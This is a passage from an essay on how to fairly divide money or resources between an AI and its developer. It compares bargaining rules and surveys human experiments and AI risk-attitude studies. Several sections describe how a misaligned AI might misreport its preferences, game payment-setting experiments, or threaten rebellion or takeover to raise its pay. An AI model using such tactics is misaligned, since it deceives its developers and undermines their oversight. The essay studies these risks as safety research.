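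But the tolerance, like Nash's rule, depends on the utility function, so it gives the same result for this AI as for the dying patient with the same curve. Some tolerance still seems better than none for the AI, but how much to allow is a moral decision.

### Trade when there are two goods

The envy test is more useful when there is more than one thing to divide. Suppose an AI and a group of humans share 100 units of storage and 100 units of compute. The AI values only storage, while the humans value a unit of either equally. An equal split gives each side 50 units of each, so the AI has 50 units of compute that it can't use. It offers to trade them for the humans' storage, one for one, and the humans agree because they don't mind which they have. The AI ends up with all the storage and the humans with all the compute.

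Supply matches demand only if storage and compute trade one for one. If storage cost more than compute, the humans would want only compute, and there wouldn't be enough of it. If storage cost less, both sides would want only storage.

Now neither side envies the other and nothing goes to waste. However, the AI has twice as much storage as before the trade, and the humans are exactly as well off as they were. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, accept that this is a valid objection to trade from equal shares, since a party with flexible tastes may get no reward for being flexible. The alternative they consider is to equalise percentages of satisfaction, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does. If the AI gets x units of storage, this requires

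x/100 = (200 − x)/200,

so the AI gets about 67 units of storage, and the humans get the other 33 and all the compute.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin nevertheless prefer trade, and one of their examples shows why. Suppose three AIs each want a different one of three goods, and a human wants all three equally. Trade gives each AI three quarters of the good it wants and the human a quarter of each good. Equal percentages give the human half of each good, although there are four parties.

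Equal percentages can also hurt a party when a new good arrives that it doesn't want but the others do. What the others have is now a smaller percentage of everything they would like, so equalizing the percentages may mean taking something from the first party. Trade from equal shares never makes anyone worse off when there is more to divide, provided that each unit of a good is worth as much to a party as the last.

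Under the same condition, trade from equal shares gives the same result as Nash's rule. Nash's rule gives the running AI only 4.6% of the money, but it would give this AI all the storage, which is half of the total. So an AI that is particular about what kind of resource it gets doesn't have to accept a smaller amount.

But trade doesn't settle what to do when a party has limited needs. If the AI wanted only 10 units of storage, it would have them from the start, with 90 units of storage and compute left over. Thomson describes a proposal by the economist Andreu Mas-Colell to give the other parties any purchasing power that a satisfied party leaves unspent. With a single good, this gives the same result as the uniform rule.

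A second good can also remove the nearly satiable AI's envy. With $457, the AI would gain only about 1% of its maximum utility by swapping shares with the developer. If the developer also promises to store the AI's weights permanently, and the AI values this more than that last 1%, it will prefer $457 and the promise to the developer's $9,543, even though the promise may look like a small favour used to buy off a large claim.

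The developer could also abuse the test by choosing which goods to divide. If it first turned all the storage into compute, the AI would envy nobody, because neither side would have anything the AI wanted. Dworkin noticed this problem and imagined someone exchanging the island's resources for plovers' eggs and old claret, then dividing these equally. A person who disliked both would envy nobody but would still have good reason to complain. In Dworkin's auction, people can therefore ask for the goods to be offered in different lots.

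### Whether the AI is really satisfied

So far, the AI's needs have had a known limit. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such limits are unlikely. People want only so much oxygen, but they would also like to keep improving the world, so their desires as a whole have no limit. Similarly, an AI with a hundred goals that are easy to satisfy and one that isn't would still want all the resources it could get.

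The argument is correct, but how much it matters depends on the rule and on how much there is to share. Suppose an AI has the satiable AI's preferences and also a weak desire for money without limit. The whole $10,000 would satisfy this extra desire only a tenth as much as the first $100 satisfies its other preferences. Because the AI always prefers more money, the envy test without a tolerance requires giving it $5,000. Nash's rule still gives it $100, because the extra desire is too weak to justify taking more from the developer. If the surplus were $1 million, Nash's rule would give the AI $450,000.

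If Anyone Builds It also points out that an AI might never be sure it has achieved its goal. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep spending resources on checking the colour or defending the car against anyone who might repaint it. Each further check adds less certainty than the one before, so this uncertainty seems more likely to make a satiable preference nearly satiable than to make it steep. That would change the result of a strict envy test but hardly change the Nash payment.

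Redwood Research considers an AI whose motivations are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once its developer has satisfied the easy ones, the ambitious ones determine most of what it does, although it still has a reason not to get caught and lose its payment. A developer that saw the AI happily accept a small payment might conclude that it wanted nothing more, when the payment had satisfied only the easy motivations.

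Preferences can also change, as Jude's did when he read Hemingway. Redwood Research worries that if developers train an AI to work hard while paying it cheaply, it might adapt and stop being satisfied with cheap payments.

Finally, an AI that needs little for itself might want to give money away. Redwood Research offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it most wanted. It chose the donation in one of two trials and rejected both options in the other. Claude wrote that it wasn't confident it had stable preferences, so this is weak evidence of what it wants. But an AI that did want to pay for malaria treatment wouldn't be cheap to satisfy, even if it wanted nothing for itself, because it could use all $5,000 of an equal split and the last dollar might do about as much good as the first.

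### Holding the unused share in trust

The uniform rule gives the satiable AI's other $4,900 to the developer immediately and permanently. A more cautious approach is to pay the AI $100 and put the $4,900 in trust. If the AI later wants something that costs more, or wants to give money away, it can ask the trustees for it. If it hasn't done so after, say, ten years, the money goes back to the developer.

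A trust wastes much less than giving the AI an equal share that it never spends. The trustees can invest the money and pay the income to the developer in the meantime. If there is a 10% chance that the AI will eventually ask for the whole sum, the developer gets back $4,410 on average. Money suits this arrangement better than compute, because nobody can save an idle hour on a computer. The foundation that Redwood Research proposed for paying AIs could hold money in this way for an AI that doesn't yet know what it wants.

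The main difficulty is deciding who can claim the money. The developer may have retrained the AI several times in ten years, or replaced it with a successor that has different goals. If the original AI wanted only $100 and no longer exists, paying its successor may not be fair to anyone. The trust would need trustees whom the developer doesn't control and a rule about which changes an AI can go through and still keep its claim. This may be too much trouble for a $10,000 deal. A trust makes more sense for large sums, where a mistake about what the AI wants would also be more serious.

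### When humans are easy to satisfy

Shulman and Bostrom describe a division with the roles reversed. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, all to digital minds that benefit enormously from resources, or 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would consider the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as having everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% would be far more than humans have today.

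This is a useful test of consistency. Someone who thinks 0.01% is a fair share for humans because it leaves them 90% satisfied should also think $230 of the $10,000 is fair to the nearly satiable AI, which reaches 90% of its maximum utility at that amount. Someone who thinks humans would deserve far more than 0.01%, however satisfied they were, should be uneasy about paying the AI 4.6%.

One way to distinguish the two cases is to count heads. If there were 9,999 digital minds for every human, 0.01% would be an equal share per head, and even someone who judged fairness only by resources could accept it. One AI and one developer are two parties, so an equal share for the AI would be half. Humans also already own nearly everything, whereas the AI starts with nothing, but that would be an odd reason to favour humans in a theory that is supposed to correct for unequal starting points. Shulman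 and Bostrom present their division as a compromise that does well on several moral views and might prevent conflict, and they don't claim that it is fair in any of these senses.

People might also doubt that humans would be satisfied. Future generations might want more than people do now, and some people would want to spend a larger share on helping others. These are good reasons to reserve more for humans than they currently want, and they also apply to an AI whose preferences might change or that might want to give money away.

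Shulman and Bostrom think the hardest part would be making the arrangement last, because the digital minds would outnumber humans and think faster. A party with a tiny share may have everything it wants and still be unable to stop others taking it. Humans with 0.01% of the world's resources would therefore have a reason to want more, even if they had nothing else to spend it on. An AI with $100 might want more for the same reason, though the money would protect it only if it could hire someone to defend its interests.

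## Preferences that are misreported, mismeasured or trained

Nash's rule pays the running AI $457 because the AI's utility levels off after a few hundred dollars. The simplest way to establish that it does is to ask the AI. But if the AI said it valued every dollar equally, and the developer believed it, the same rule would pay it $5,000.

### Lies about curvature

In 1979, the economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian examined what happens when two parties divide a single good by Nash's rule and each reports its own utility function. Both parties obviously want more of the good, so they can lie only about how sharply their utility levels off. According to Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, each party does best to report the least curved utility function it can, whatever the other reports. If neither may claim to enjoy risk, that function is a straight line,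 and when both report straight lines, they split the good equally.

This follows from the theorem that more risk-averse parties get less under Nash's rule. A party that reports a utility function closer to linear looks less risk-averse, so it gets a larger payment. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same weakness, and there the AI could raise its payment from $339 to $5,000 by misreporting. The developer can't gain from this kind of lie, because its utility is already linear. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, observes that the outcome favours whichever party is truly more risk-averse, since that party has more room to misreport.

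Some AIs have more reason to lie than others. Going from $457 to $5,000 would take the running AI from 99% of its maximum utility to practically 100%, so honesty would be better for it if there were more than about a 1% chance that the developer would discover the lie and pay nothing. The satiable AI already gets everything it wants by telling the truth. An AI with a coefficient of 0.001, whose honest payment is $2,177, would accept a risk of up to 11%. So the AIs that lose the most money by being honest lose the least utility, and a small penalty might be enough to keep them honest.

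Crawford and Varian's result depends on barring the parties from reporting a taste for risk. Gómez sees no reason why a party willing to lie should respect this limit. Without it, the parties' claims can be so incompatible that Nash's rule no longer applies, and in Gómez's model a coin toss then decides who gets everything. Any division that both parties like at least as much as the coin toss can be an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither party could do better by changing only its own report. The AI finds $69 as good as a coin toss for the whole $10,000, and the developer finds $5,000 as good, so the AI's payment could be anywhere from $69 to $5,000.

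Whoever commits to a report first has the advantage. Nash's rule always gives each party at least half of the largest gain it reports, so a developer could claim that keeping $9,931 would be only half as good as keeping all $10,000. The AI would then have to choose between $69 and the coin toss.

### Lies about which goods matter

When there are several goods, the parties can also lie about which ones they like, and no single report is best whatever the other party says. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) considers a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Under any of these rules, the result of trading from equal shares according to the parties' true preferences can be reached in an equilibrium of the reporting game. Kıbrıs explains that, if both parties report linear utility functions, every such equilibrium also gives the same result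 as some trade from equal shares.

In the earlier example, the AI wants only storage and the humans value storage and compute equally, so with honest reports Nash's rule gives the AI all 100 units of storage and the humans all 100 units of compute. But if the AI reports honestly that compute is worthless to it, the humans can gain by claiming that compute is nearly worthless to them too. Nash's rule then divides the storage about equally and still gives the humans all the compute, so they get about 150 units instead of 100.

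The AI can prevent this by claiming to value both goods equally. If the humans truthfully report the same, many divisions tie under Nash's rule, and the parties can choose the one in which the AI takes the storage. The humans can't get more than 100 units by changing their report, and the AI already has everything it wants. Its lie therefore leads to the same result as honest trade from equal shares.

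Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proves a similar result for the rule that scales each party's utility from 0 to 1 and maximises the sum. In the running example, that rule gives an honest AI $461, but the equal split is an equilibrium if both sides can lie. Each side uses a different lie here, claiming that its first $5,000 brings it nearly all of its satisfaction, so that taking any of that money away would reduce the total.

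These theorems support a practical argument for equal shares. If neither party can check the other's reported preferences, rules based on utility may lead to an equal split anyway, so the parties might as well split equally from the start.

### An AI that its developer can inspect

An AI's report may be much easier to check than a person's. A developer can offer an AI the same choice thousands of times in different words, read its reasoning and study its internal activity. If these checks revealed the AI's preferences perfectly, the running AI would get $457 whatever it reported.

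But the AI can't inspect the developer in the same way. If the developer knows the AI's true curve and can claim any curve for itself, it can limit the AI's share to $69. More realistically, the developer could lie about the value of the work, for example by saying that the $10,000 job was worth only $2,000. The AI would then get $1,000 instead of $5,000 under an equal split, and $290 instead of $457 under Nash's rule. Lies about preferences don't affect an equal split, but a lie about the surplus costs the AI far more under an equal split than under Nash's rule. An AI that will receive a share of the money therefore needs someone independent to check the developer's accounts.

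The uniform rule gives neither party a reason to lie about how much it wants, so the satiable AI can simply ask for $100. But the rule doesn't help with a nearly satiable AI, because that AI really does want all the money and so gets half.

### Payment that rewards demands

An AI's preferences can also raise its pay even when it reports them honestly. An AI might reveal that it is misaligned before anyone has agreed on a price, because opening negotiations might have given it away. One proposal is then *no-regret* payment, in which the developer later pays the AI enough that it doesn't regret having helped, plus a generous margin. The promise covers only help that the developer would have been enthusiastic about in advance.

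Paying AIs just enough that they don't regret helping can reward ruthless AIs more than decent ones. Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and would happily destroy humanity to make them, while another wants staples but objects to harming people. Both have the same utility function over money as the AI in the running example. Each has a 50% chance of taking over through a security hole, which it helps its developer fix. If payment is certain, the paperclip maximiser needs about $69 to have no regrets. A cent is enough for the staple maximiser, because it would never have used the security hole. The staple maximiser therefore gets almost nothing for the same work because it was less dangerous.

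In the worst case, an AI could have a reason to make its own preferences more aggressive before it helped. Humans might later detect this with better technology, and the rule could exclude payment for it. Removing the penalty for scruples is harder. The developer could pay each AI the $69 it would have needed if neither had any scruples. But then the staple maximiser would be compensated for giving up a rebellion it was never going to attempt, and employers don't normally owe honest employees money for not stealing.

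Nash's rule has a milder version of the problem. If the AI would otherwise attempt a rebellion with a 50% chance of success, its utility without a deal is 0.5 instead of 0. Even if the developer's position without a deal stays the same, the AI's payment rises from $457 to $525.

Paying the two AIs by the value they produce treats them equally. If fixing the security hole is worth $10,000 and each AI gets a tenth of the value it produces, both receive $1,000, regardless of what they want or what they would have done to get it. This works only if the value is measured against the AI not helping, rather than against the worst it could have done.

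Value-based payment also can't guarantee cooperation. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance at the universe would regret giving up that chance for $1,000, or even for the full $10,000. No-regret payment is better for buying help from dangerous AIs, while value-based payment is easier to defend as fair. If a developer pays more than the fair amount because an AI is threatening, it should treat the extra as a cost of safety, because calling it part of the AI's fair share would imply that the staple maximiser deserved less.

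### Finding out what an AI would settle for

If a developer can't rely on what an AI says, it can watch what the AI chooses. Redwood Research proposed a procedure for this in 2026, as part of its case for satisfying preferences that cost little:

1. Pick a task of the kind the AI normally does.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for when the AI loses the gamble, such as no payment or the average reward from recent training.
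3. Choose a target level of satisfaction, such as 99%.
4. Look for a cheap payment S such that the AI is roughly indifferent between getting S for certain and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
5. Repeat this for other tasks, and work out how S varies with the task.

The developer then gives the AI S in normal use as long as it doesn't catch the AI undermining the developer's control. It can add a small bonus for good work.

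If the most the running AI could win were the whole $10,000, this procedure would set S at about $461. That is almost exactly the Nash payment, but it depends on the developer's choice of 99%. At 90%, the payment would be $230. The procedure is meant to find a payment that keeps the AI cooperative. It doesn't compare the AI's gain with the developer's, so it can't show that the payment is fair.

The trial on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how difficult even this can be. Redwood Research gave the model a draft of the proposal and asked it about the Stamp Act's role in the American Revolution. It then offered Claude the choice described earlier, between a $50 donation and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing Claude wanted most. In the first of two samples, the cheap thing could cost at most $50, so the donation was never worse than the gamble, and Claude's choice of the donation revealed very little.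 The second sample fixed this by raising the limit to $60, but Claude refused to choose. It denied having hidden preferences of the kind the proposal described, and said that picking a charity would just be matching the pattern of a helpful AI's answer.

Two samples with no point of indifference don't measure a preference or show that Claude has none. A summary of its reasoning in the second sample included the claim that it was not "a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up", which suggests that it may have thought such preferences were unwelcome. An AI might also doubt that the developer will pay, or worry that admitting to unintended preferences will make people trust it less. If training has taught it to deny having preferences, its denials are poor evidence of whether it has any.

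Crawford and Varian's theorem predicts that bargainers will exaggerate how much they value extra money, but Claude did the opposite. If a developer believed its denials and used them to set a utility-based share, Claude would get nothing, although its share on the resource measure wouldn't change.

Larger samples wouldn't help much if the stakes stayed at $50. A risk-neutral AI would find $45 for certain as good as a 90% chance of $50, and the AI in the running example would find about $43.70 as good. An experimenter could easily miss a difference of $1.30. Yet under Nash's rule, the risk-neutral AI would receive $5,000 and the other would receive $457.

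An AI that knows the purpose of the experiment can also manipulate it. Suppose it turns down a guaranteed $1,000 for a 99% chance of $10,000 so that it appears to need more. The running AI loses about 1% of its maximum utility, once. If the developer then raises S for every later task, the AI could gain nearly 1% on each of them. An AI that cared only about its current score would have no reason to do this.

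The procedure doesn't work for some preferences. If an AI wants its developer to store its weights permanently, for example, the developer can't honestly offer storage in one trial and withhold it in the next. Redwood Research suggests using the AI's own reports or hypothetical choices in such cases, but the AI could again lie. Redwood also warns that an AI may treat an artificial lottery differently from uncertainty about its own abilities. An AI that overestimates its abilities might accept a sensible payment in the experiment and still attempt a rebellion that was likely to fail.

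### How stable the measurements are

Other experiments have measured attitudes to risk directly. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports attitudes that are reproducible, specific to each model, and different between model families and generations. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use utility functions, because it suggests that there is something to measure. But a developer would have to repeat the measurement for each new model, and two generations could be owed different amounts for the same job.

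*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that the answer also depends on how much money is at stake. It measured each model's *risk premium*, the percentage of a gamble's average value that the model would give up for certainty. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 10% to 24%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The frontier models may be copying a human pattern in their training data, or later training may make them more careful when more is at stake.

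None of these models resembles the AI in the running example, which would value a coin toss for $10 million at only $69, a premium of almost 100%. Suppose premiums of 5% to 24% came from coin tosses between nothing and some amount of money, and that utility was a power of the money received. Nash's rule would then give the models between about $4,200 and $4,800 of a $10,000 surplus. If models valued their own pay this way, it would hardly matter whether their developers used Nash's rule or an equal split.

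That is a big assumption, because a model may be cautious with a client's money and have no attitude to money of its own. The measurements are still a reason not to treat current models as nearly satiable. An AI with a really flat curve would most likely have got it from its developer.

### Training an AI to want less

*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes that developers train AIs to have roughly the utility function of the AI in the running example, with a coefficient α of 0.01. Developers could describe this risk aversion in the document that sets out how the AI should behave, train the AI on texts about risk-averse AIs, or reward cautious answers to hypothetical choices. A more ambitious method is to offer the AI real lotteries during training and let it spend what it wins, subject to safety checks.

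Another method builds risk aversion into ordinary training for ability. The developer pays the AI along with each training reward, and sets the payments so that every unit of reward adds the same utility under the target utility function. If each success should add 0.1 to the AI's utility, the first success earns $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An AI that learns to maximise its reward in this way also learns to behave as if it had the target utility function.

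Some evidence suggests that this sort of training can work. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tested four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The researchers wrote a short description of a risk-averse character, such as one that takes a guaranteed $40 over a coin toss for $100 but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5. They then used a copy of each model with this description in its prompt to teach a copy without it. The two Gemma models learned to choose almost as their teachers did, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard test.

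The results show that developers can already push an AI's curve in a chosen direction but can't set it exactly, which would matter for pay. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the largest Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also unintentionally came to favor immediate rewards more. Statements about what the model was like worked better than instructions about what to do, and adding more worked examples usually made the results worse. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for payment to secure an AI's cooperation.

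If they could, they would have a lot of control over what the AI was owed. The table shows the payment for the same $10,000 job under three coefficients. For the rules that need an exchange rate, K is $10,000, so taking the AI from no satisfaction to full satisfaction counts as much as a $10,000 gain for the developer.

| Rule | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | $69 | $457 | $4,994 |
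| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $52 | $339 | $4,994 |
| Largest sum | $69 | $461 | $0 |
| Equal gains | $52 | $339 | $9,901 |
| Equal split | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 saves the developer $388 per job under Nash's rule. The AI in the last column would get only about 1% of full satisfaction even from the whole $10,000. The largest-sum rule gives it nothing because the developer gains more from every dollar, while the equal-gains rule gives it nearly everything. The equal split is the only rule unaffected by the training.

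### The safety case

Thornley and MacAskill propose the training to make cooperation affordable, not to save on wages. A risk-neutral AI might want more than half the universe and might not believe such an offer. For an AI with α at 0.01, the wage of about 10 cents a day would be enough. If the AI produces 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, that is roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charged for their best models' output in 2026. The AI would also be hard to bribe. It would turn down an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it saw a 51% chance that its developer would pay it $394 and at most a 50% chance that the outsider would keep the promise.

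The safety case doesn't support making AIs as risk-averse as possible. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At α = 0.01, cooperation has a utility of 0.50 and theft only 0.09, so the AI cooperates. At α = 0.1, cooperation has a utility of 0.51 and theft 0.63. A developer that raised α to 0.1 would cut the AI's Nash payment to $69, but the AI would then prefer theft to cooperation.

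The proposal also recommends paying well above the minimum. A further reason for this is that real AIs will have messy preferences rather than a neat utility function, and larger offers are more likely to work on them. Generosity may also cost humans less than it seems, because an AI that turns out to be aligned will probably spend its wages on things that humans value. But there is a limit, because misaligned AIs could use their money to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill think this isn't a serious danger, partly because the sums are small. An AI that did a thousand jobs and received an equal split of each would have $5 million.

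### Whether the trained curve should count

If an employer gave workers a harmless pill that made them content with a tenth of their wages, then cut their wages and kept the difference, most people would object. They would object even though the workers were as satisfied as before and nobody had deceived or threatened them. Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit poor circumstances *adaptive preferences*, and many doubt that satisfying such wants is enough for justice. The same concern applies to an AI trained to want less, because whoever trains it benefits from the change, as the employer does.

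The comparison is imperfect because the workers had other preferences before they took the pill, while an AI has no natural preferences for its developer to restore. Any training will give it some curve, and a developer that ignored the question would still be responsible for the result. It would be strange to say that the AI is entitled to the pay of a risk-neutral AI that never existed. The AI also can't easily complain that training made it worse off, since different training might have produced a different AI, or one too dangerous for anyone to use.

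Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI with this utility function would have little reason to abandon it on reflection, because its preferences are consistent and nobody could exploit them through a series of bad bets. This is a good reason to expect the training to last, but a weaker reason to think the AI's low pay is fair, because a person can have consistent preferences and still want too little.

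The most extreme case is an AI trained to care about points that its developer awards for free. Thornley and MacAskill advise against relying on points, since the AI might also care about something else and rebel to get it. If the training worked perfectly, though, the AI would reach maximum satisfaction without receiving any resources, and the developer would keep all $10,000. Someone who judges fairness only by satisfied preferences must call this an excellent deal for both sides. If that seems wrong, part of the objection must be to what the AI receives or to how it came to want so little.

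An AI's preferences have to come from somewhere, but that doesn't mean they should determine its pay. A developer can train an AI to be risk-averse for safety and still pay it by a rule that doesn't depend on the trained utility curve, such as a fixed fraction of the value it produces. The developer could also apply Nash's rule to a standard curve that an independent party chose before training. Under either rule, making the AI easier to satisfy would no longer save the developer money, so the developer would have less reason to make it more risk-averse than safety requires. The AI would also have less reason to lie about its preferences, since lying wouldn't raise its pay.

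This separation is the best response to the problem of trained preferences, at least when the payments are too small to be dangerous. For larger sums, safety may require the developer to hold some of the money in trust or restrict how the AI spends it. That would justify limiting the AI's control over its share, but wouldn't by itself justify giving the money to the developer.

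## What people and language models choose when the measures conflict

Since the 1970s, economists have run laboratory experiments on how people share something that is worth more to one of them than to another. Most of these experiments separate the resource people divide, such as poker chips, from the benefit they get from it, such as the cash each chip is worth. Under Nash's rule, the division of chips shouldn't change when the cash value of one player's chips doubles, but in practice it changes a great deal.

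### Chips, lottery tickets and hens

In Nydegger and Owen's *Two-person bargaining* (1974), ten pairs of people divided a dollar, and all of them split it equally. Another ten pairs also split a dollar equally when one player could get at most 60 cents, as Nash's independence condition requires. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. If utility is linear in money, Nash's rule gives each player 30 chips. But all ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player who got one cent per chip and 20 to the other, so that both received 40 cents. They equalized the benefit rather than the resource, which violates scale invariance.

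Nydegger and Owen suspected that people compare their gains with each other's whenever they can, and a later experiment supports this. Nydegger made comparison harder by building a separate utility scale for each player, and scale invariance then seemed to hold (*Independent utility scaling and the nash bargaining model*, 1977).

The poker-chip experiment treated cents as if they were utility. Roth and Malouf avoided this in 1979 by having pairs divide lottery tickets. Each player had a personal prize, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning it. Since each player got either the prize or nothing, a 40% chance gave 40% of the maximum utility, however cautious the player was. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore both predict an equal split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are.

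In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 67% of the tickets on average. (Equal expected winnings would have required 75%.)

An equal split of the tickets leaves both players exactly 50% satisfied, in the same sense that the AI is 99% satisfied with $457. But players who could see the prizes usually moved away from equal percentages to bring the expected dollars closer together. If ordinary people's choices are evidence of what is fair, this counts against treating the AI's 99% and the developer's 95% as a sign of fair treatment.

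In 1982 Roth and Malouf had players divide chips worth one cent to one player and three cents to the other. When the players knew these values and had 100 chips to divide, the player with the one-cent chips got about 35 more chips than the other on average. Equal money would have required a gap of 50, so the typical deal was a compromise between equal chips and equal money. The results varied more than in the face-to-face experiment, perhaps because these players bargained anonymously through computers.

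When the players didn't know what each other's chips were worth, they mostly took equal numbers of chips. They did this even in games where each chip one player got meant two fewer for the other, although Nash's rule would have given one of them twice as many as the other. People seem to equalize whatever both sides can see. A developer and an AI would both see the money, so on this evidence they might share it equally.

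Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, ran a larger test with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and could chat and make as many offers as they liked. Every egg earned its owner one euro cent or one yen. The twelve versions of the task differed in how many eggs each player's hens laid, how many hens each player would have without a deal, and whether a tax applied to high earnings.

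In the clearest test, one player's hens laid one egg each and the other's laid two, and each player would get 30 hens without a deal. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both predict 75 hens each, which would earn one player twice as much as the other. Of the 92 pairs that reached an agreement, only 15 chose this split, while 59 gave 100 hens to the player whose hens laid one egg and 50 to the other, so that both earned 100.

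Across all twelve versions, 45.5% of agreements gave both players equal earnings. Nash's rule predicted 27.7% of the agreements, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule 12.7%. The Nash figure overstates the support for his rule, because more than half of its correct predictions came from two versions in which it also predicts equal earnings. In the other ten versions, equal earnings account for 36% of agreements and Nash's rule for 14%. The result doesn't depend on the story about hens, since participants who divided tokens also violated scale invariance.

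Equal earnings were less common when one player had much more to fall back on. Some of these players still accepted an equal division, even though they could have earned more by walking away. When accepting cost them 17% of what they would have had without a deal, 32% of agreements were equal. That share fell to 19% when it cost them 44%, and to zero when it cost them 62%. The other agreements were far from equal, so equal earnings fits the data worse than Nash's rule when fit is measured by average distance.

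A rule called *deal-me-out* fits best by that measure. It divides earnings equally unless this would leave one player worse off than no deal would. That player then gets exactly what they would have had without a deal, and the other gets the rest. In the running example, this gives the AI $5,000. In the earlier case of the free older system, it gives the AI the whole $100 surplus, which is more than the AI gets from an equal split of the surplus or from Nash's rule.

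Participants in this experiment equalized earnings rather than hens, which counts against Nash's rule and, if the hens are the resource, against equal resources too. A defender of the resource measure could reply that the resource is money, and that people want virtual hens only as a way to get it. The equivalent for an AI would then be $5,000 each. The experiment doesn't show which interpretation is right, because it didn't measure what the money did for the people who received it.

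One of the taxed versions is closer to the case of an AI with little use for more money. One player's hens laid two eggs each, but that player kept only about a third of any earnings above 90. The most common agreement, as Nash's rule predicts, gave this player 45 hens, just enough to earn 90, and gave the other player 105. Of the 95 agreements, 28 used this split and 12 equalized earnings. But equal earnings would have been about 96 each, which is a similar outcome, and the other player would also have received more if the two had failed to agree. Navarro and Veszteg have no clear explanation for the result.

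### When equality is wasteful

Dividing a fixed sum of money equally doesn't reduce the pair's total, which may be part of its appeal. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, studied bargaining in which equality does reduce the total. Their 112 participants in Norwich faced 22 situations in which a pair had two minutes to agree on one of two or three contracts. A contract might give both players 50 points, or give one of them 40 and the other 240.

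Almost all pairs chose the equal contract when it also had the largest total. Fewer chose it as its total fell, and in some situations more than half settled on an unequal contract. Pairs also strongly tended to avoid an equal contract when another one was better for both players. So people prefer equal earnings but will give up some equality for a larger total.

Galeotti and his co-authors also found that pairs violated Nash's independence condition, which the poker-chip experiment had supported. More pairs chose the equal contract when there were two unequal alternatives than when there was one, apparently because equality then looked like a compromise. Pairs choosing between two unequal contracts often played rock-paper-scissors and almost always kept to the result.

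Roth and Malouf found that people avoid waste even when they can't see each other's prizes. In one game, one player could hold at most 60% of the lottery tickets and the other at most 30%, and both could reach their maximum at once. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60% and 30%, and only one limited both players to 30%. In another game, the players had 90% of the tickets to share, and one could hold at most 40%. Ten of 19 pairs gave that player 40% and the other 50%, while four failed to agree.

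The uniform rule, which never gives a party more than it can use, would produce the same division in both games. This is some evidence that people would be comfortable paying the satiable AI $100 and letting the developer keep the other $9,900. The evidence is weak, because 40% of the tickets is close to an equal share, whereas $100 is only 1% of the money. It is also unclear what people would do about the nearly satiable AI.

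### Needs and tastes

Bargainers have something to gain, so their agreements may not reflect what they think is fair. In *On dividing justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people with nothing at stake what a just division would be. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University, who had five minutes to answer a question about justice at the end of their entrance examination.

In the question, Jones and Smith have to share twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados, and can't trade afterwards. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Both want only the vitamin, and as much of it as possible. The fruit is the resource and the vitamin is the benefit.

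The most popular answer by far was to give Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each gets 800 milligrams. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then asked other applicants about a version in which Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit. Most again equalized the vitamin, although this cut Jones's share to four grapefruit when nothing about him had changed. Support for equalizing fell sharply only when Smith got 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, which would have left Jones with two grapefruit.

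They also asked a version about tastes, in which Jones will pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In another version, Smith will pay only 20 cents. The numbers match those in the vitamin questions, so a rule that uses only the two utility functions must give the same answers as before.

| Division | Needs: Smith gets 50 mg | Needs: 20 mg | Needs: 9.1 mg | Tastes: Smith pays 50¢ | Tastes: 20¢ |
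|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each person | 8% | 4% | 17% | 9% | 12% |
| Equal benefit | 82% | 82% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| All grapefruit to Jones, all avocados to Smith | 2% | 3% | 12% | 35% | 47% |
| Other | 8% | 11% | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 146 | 52 | 122 | 102 |

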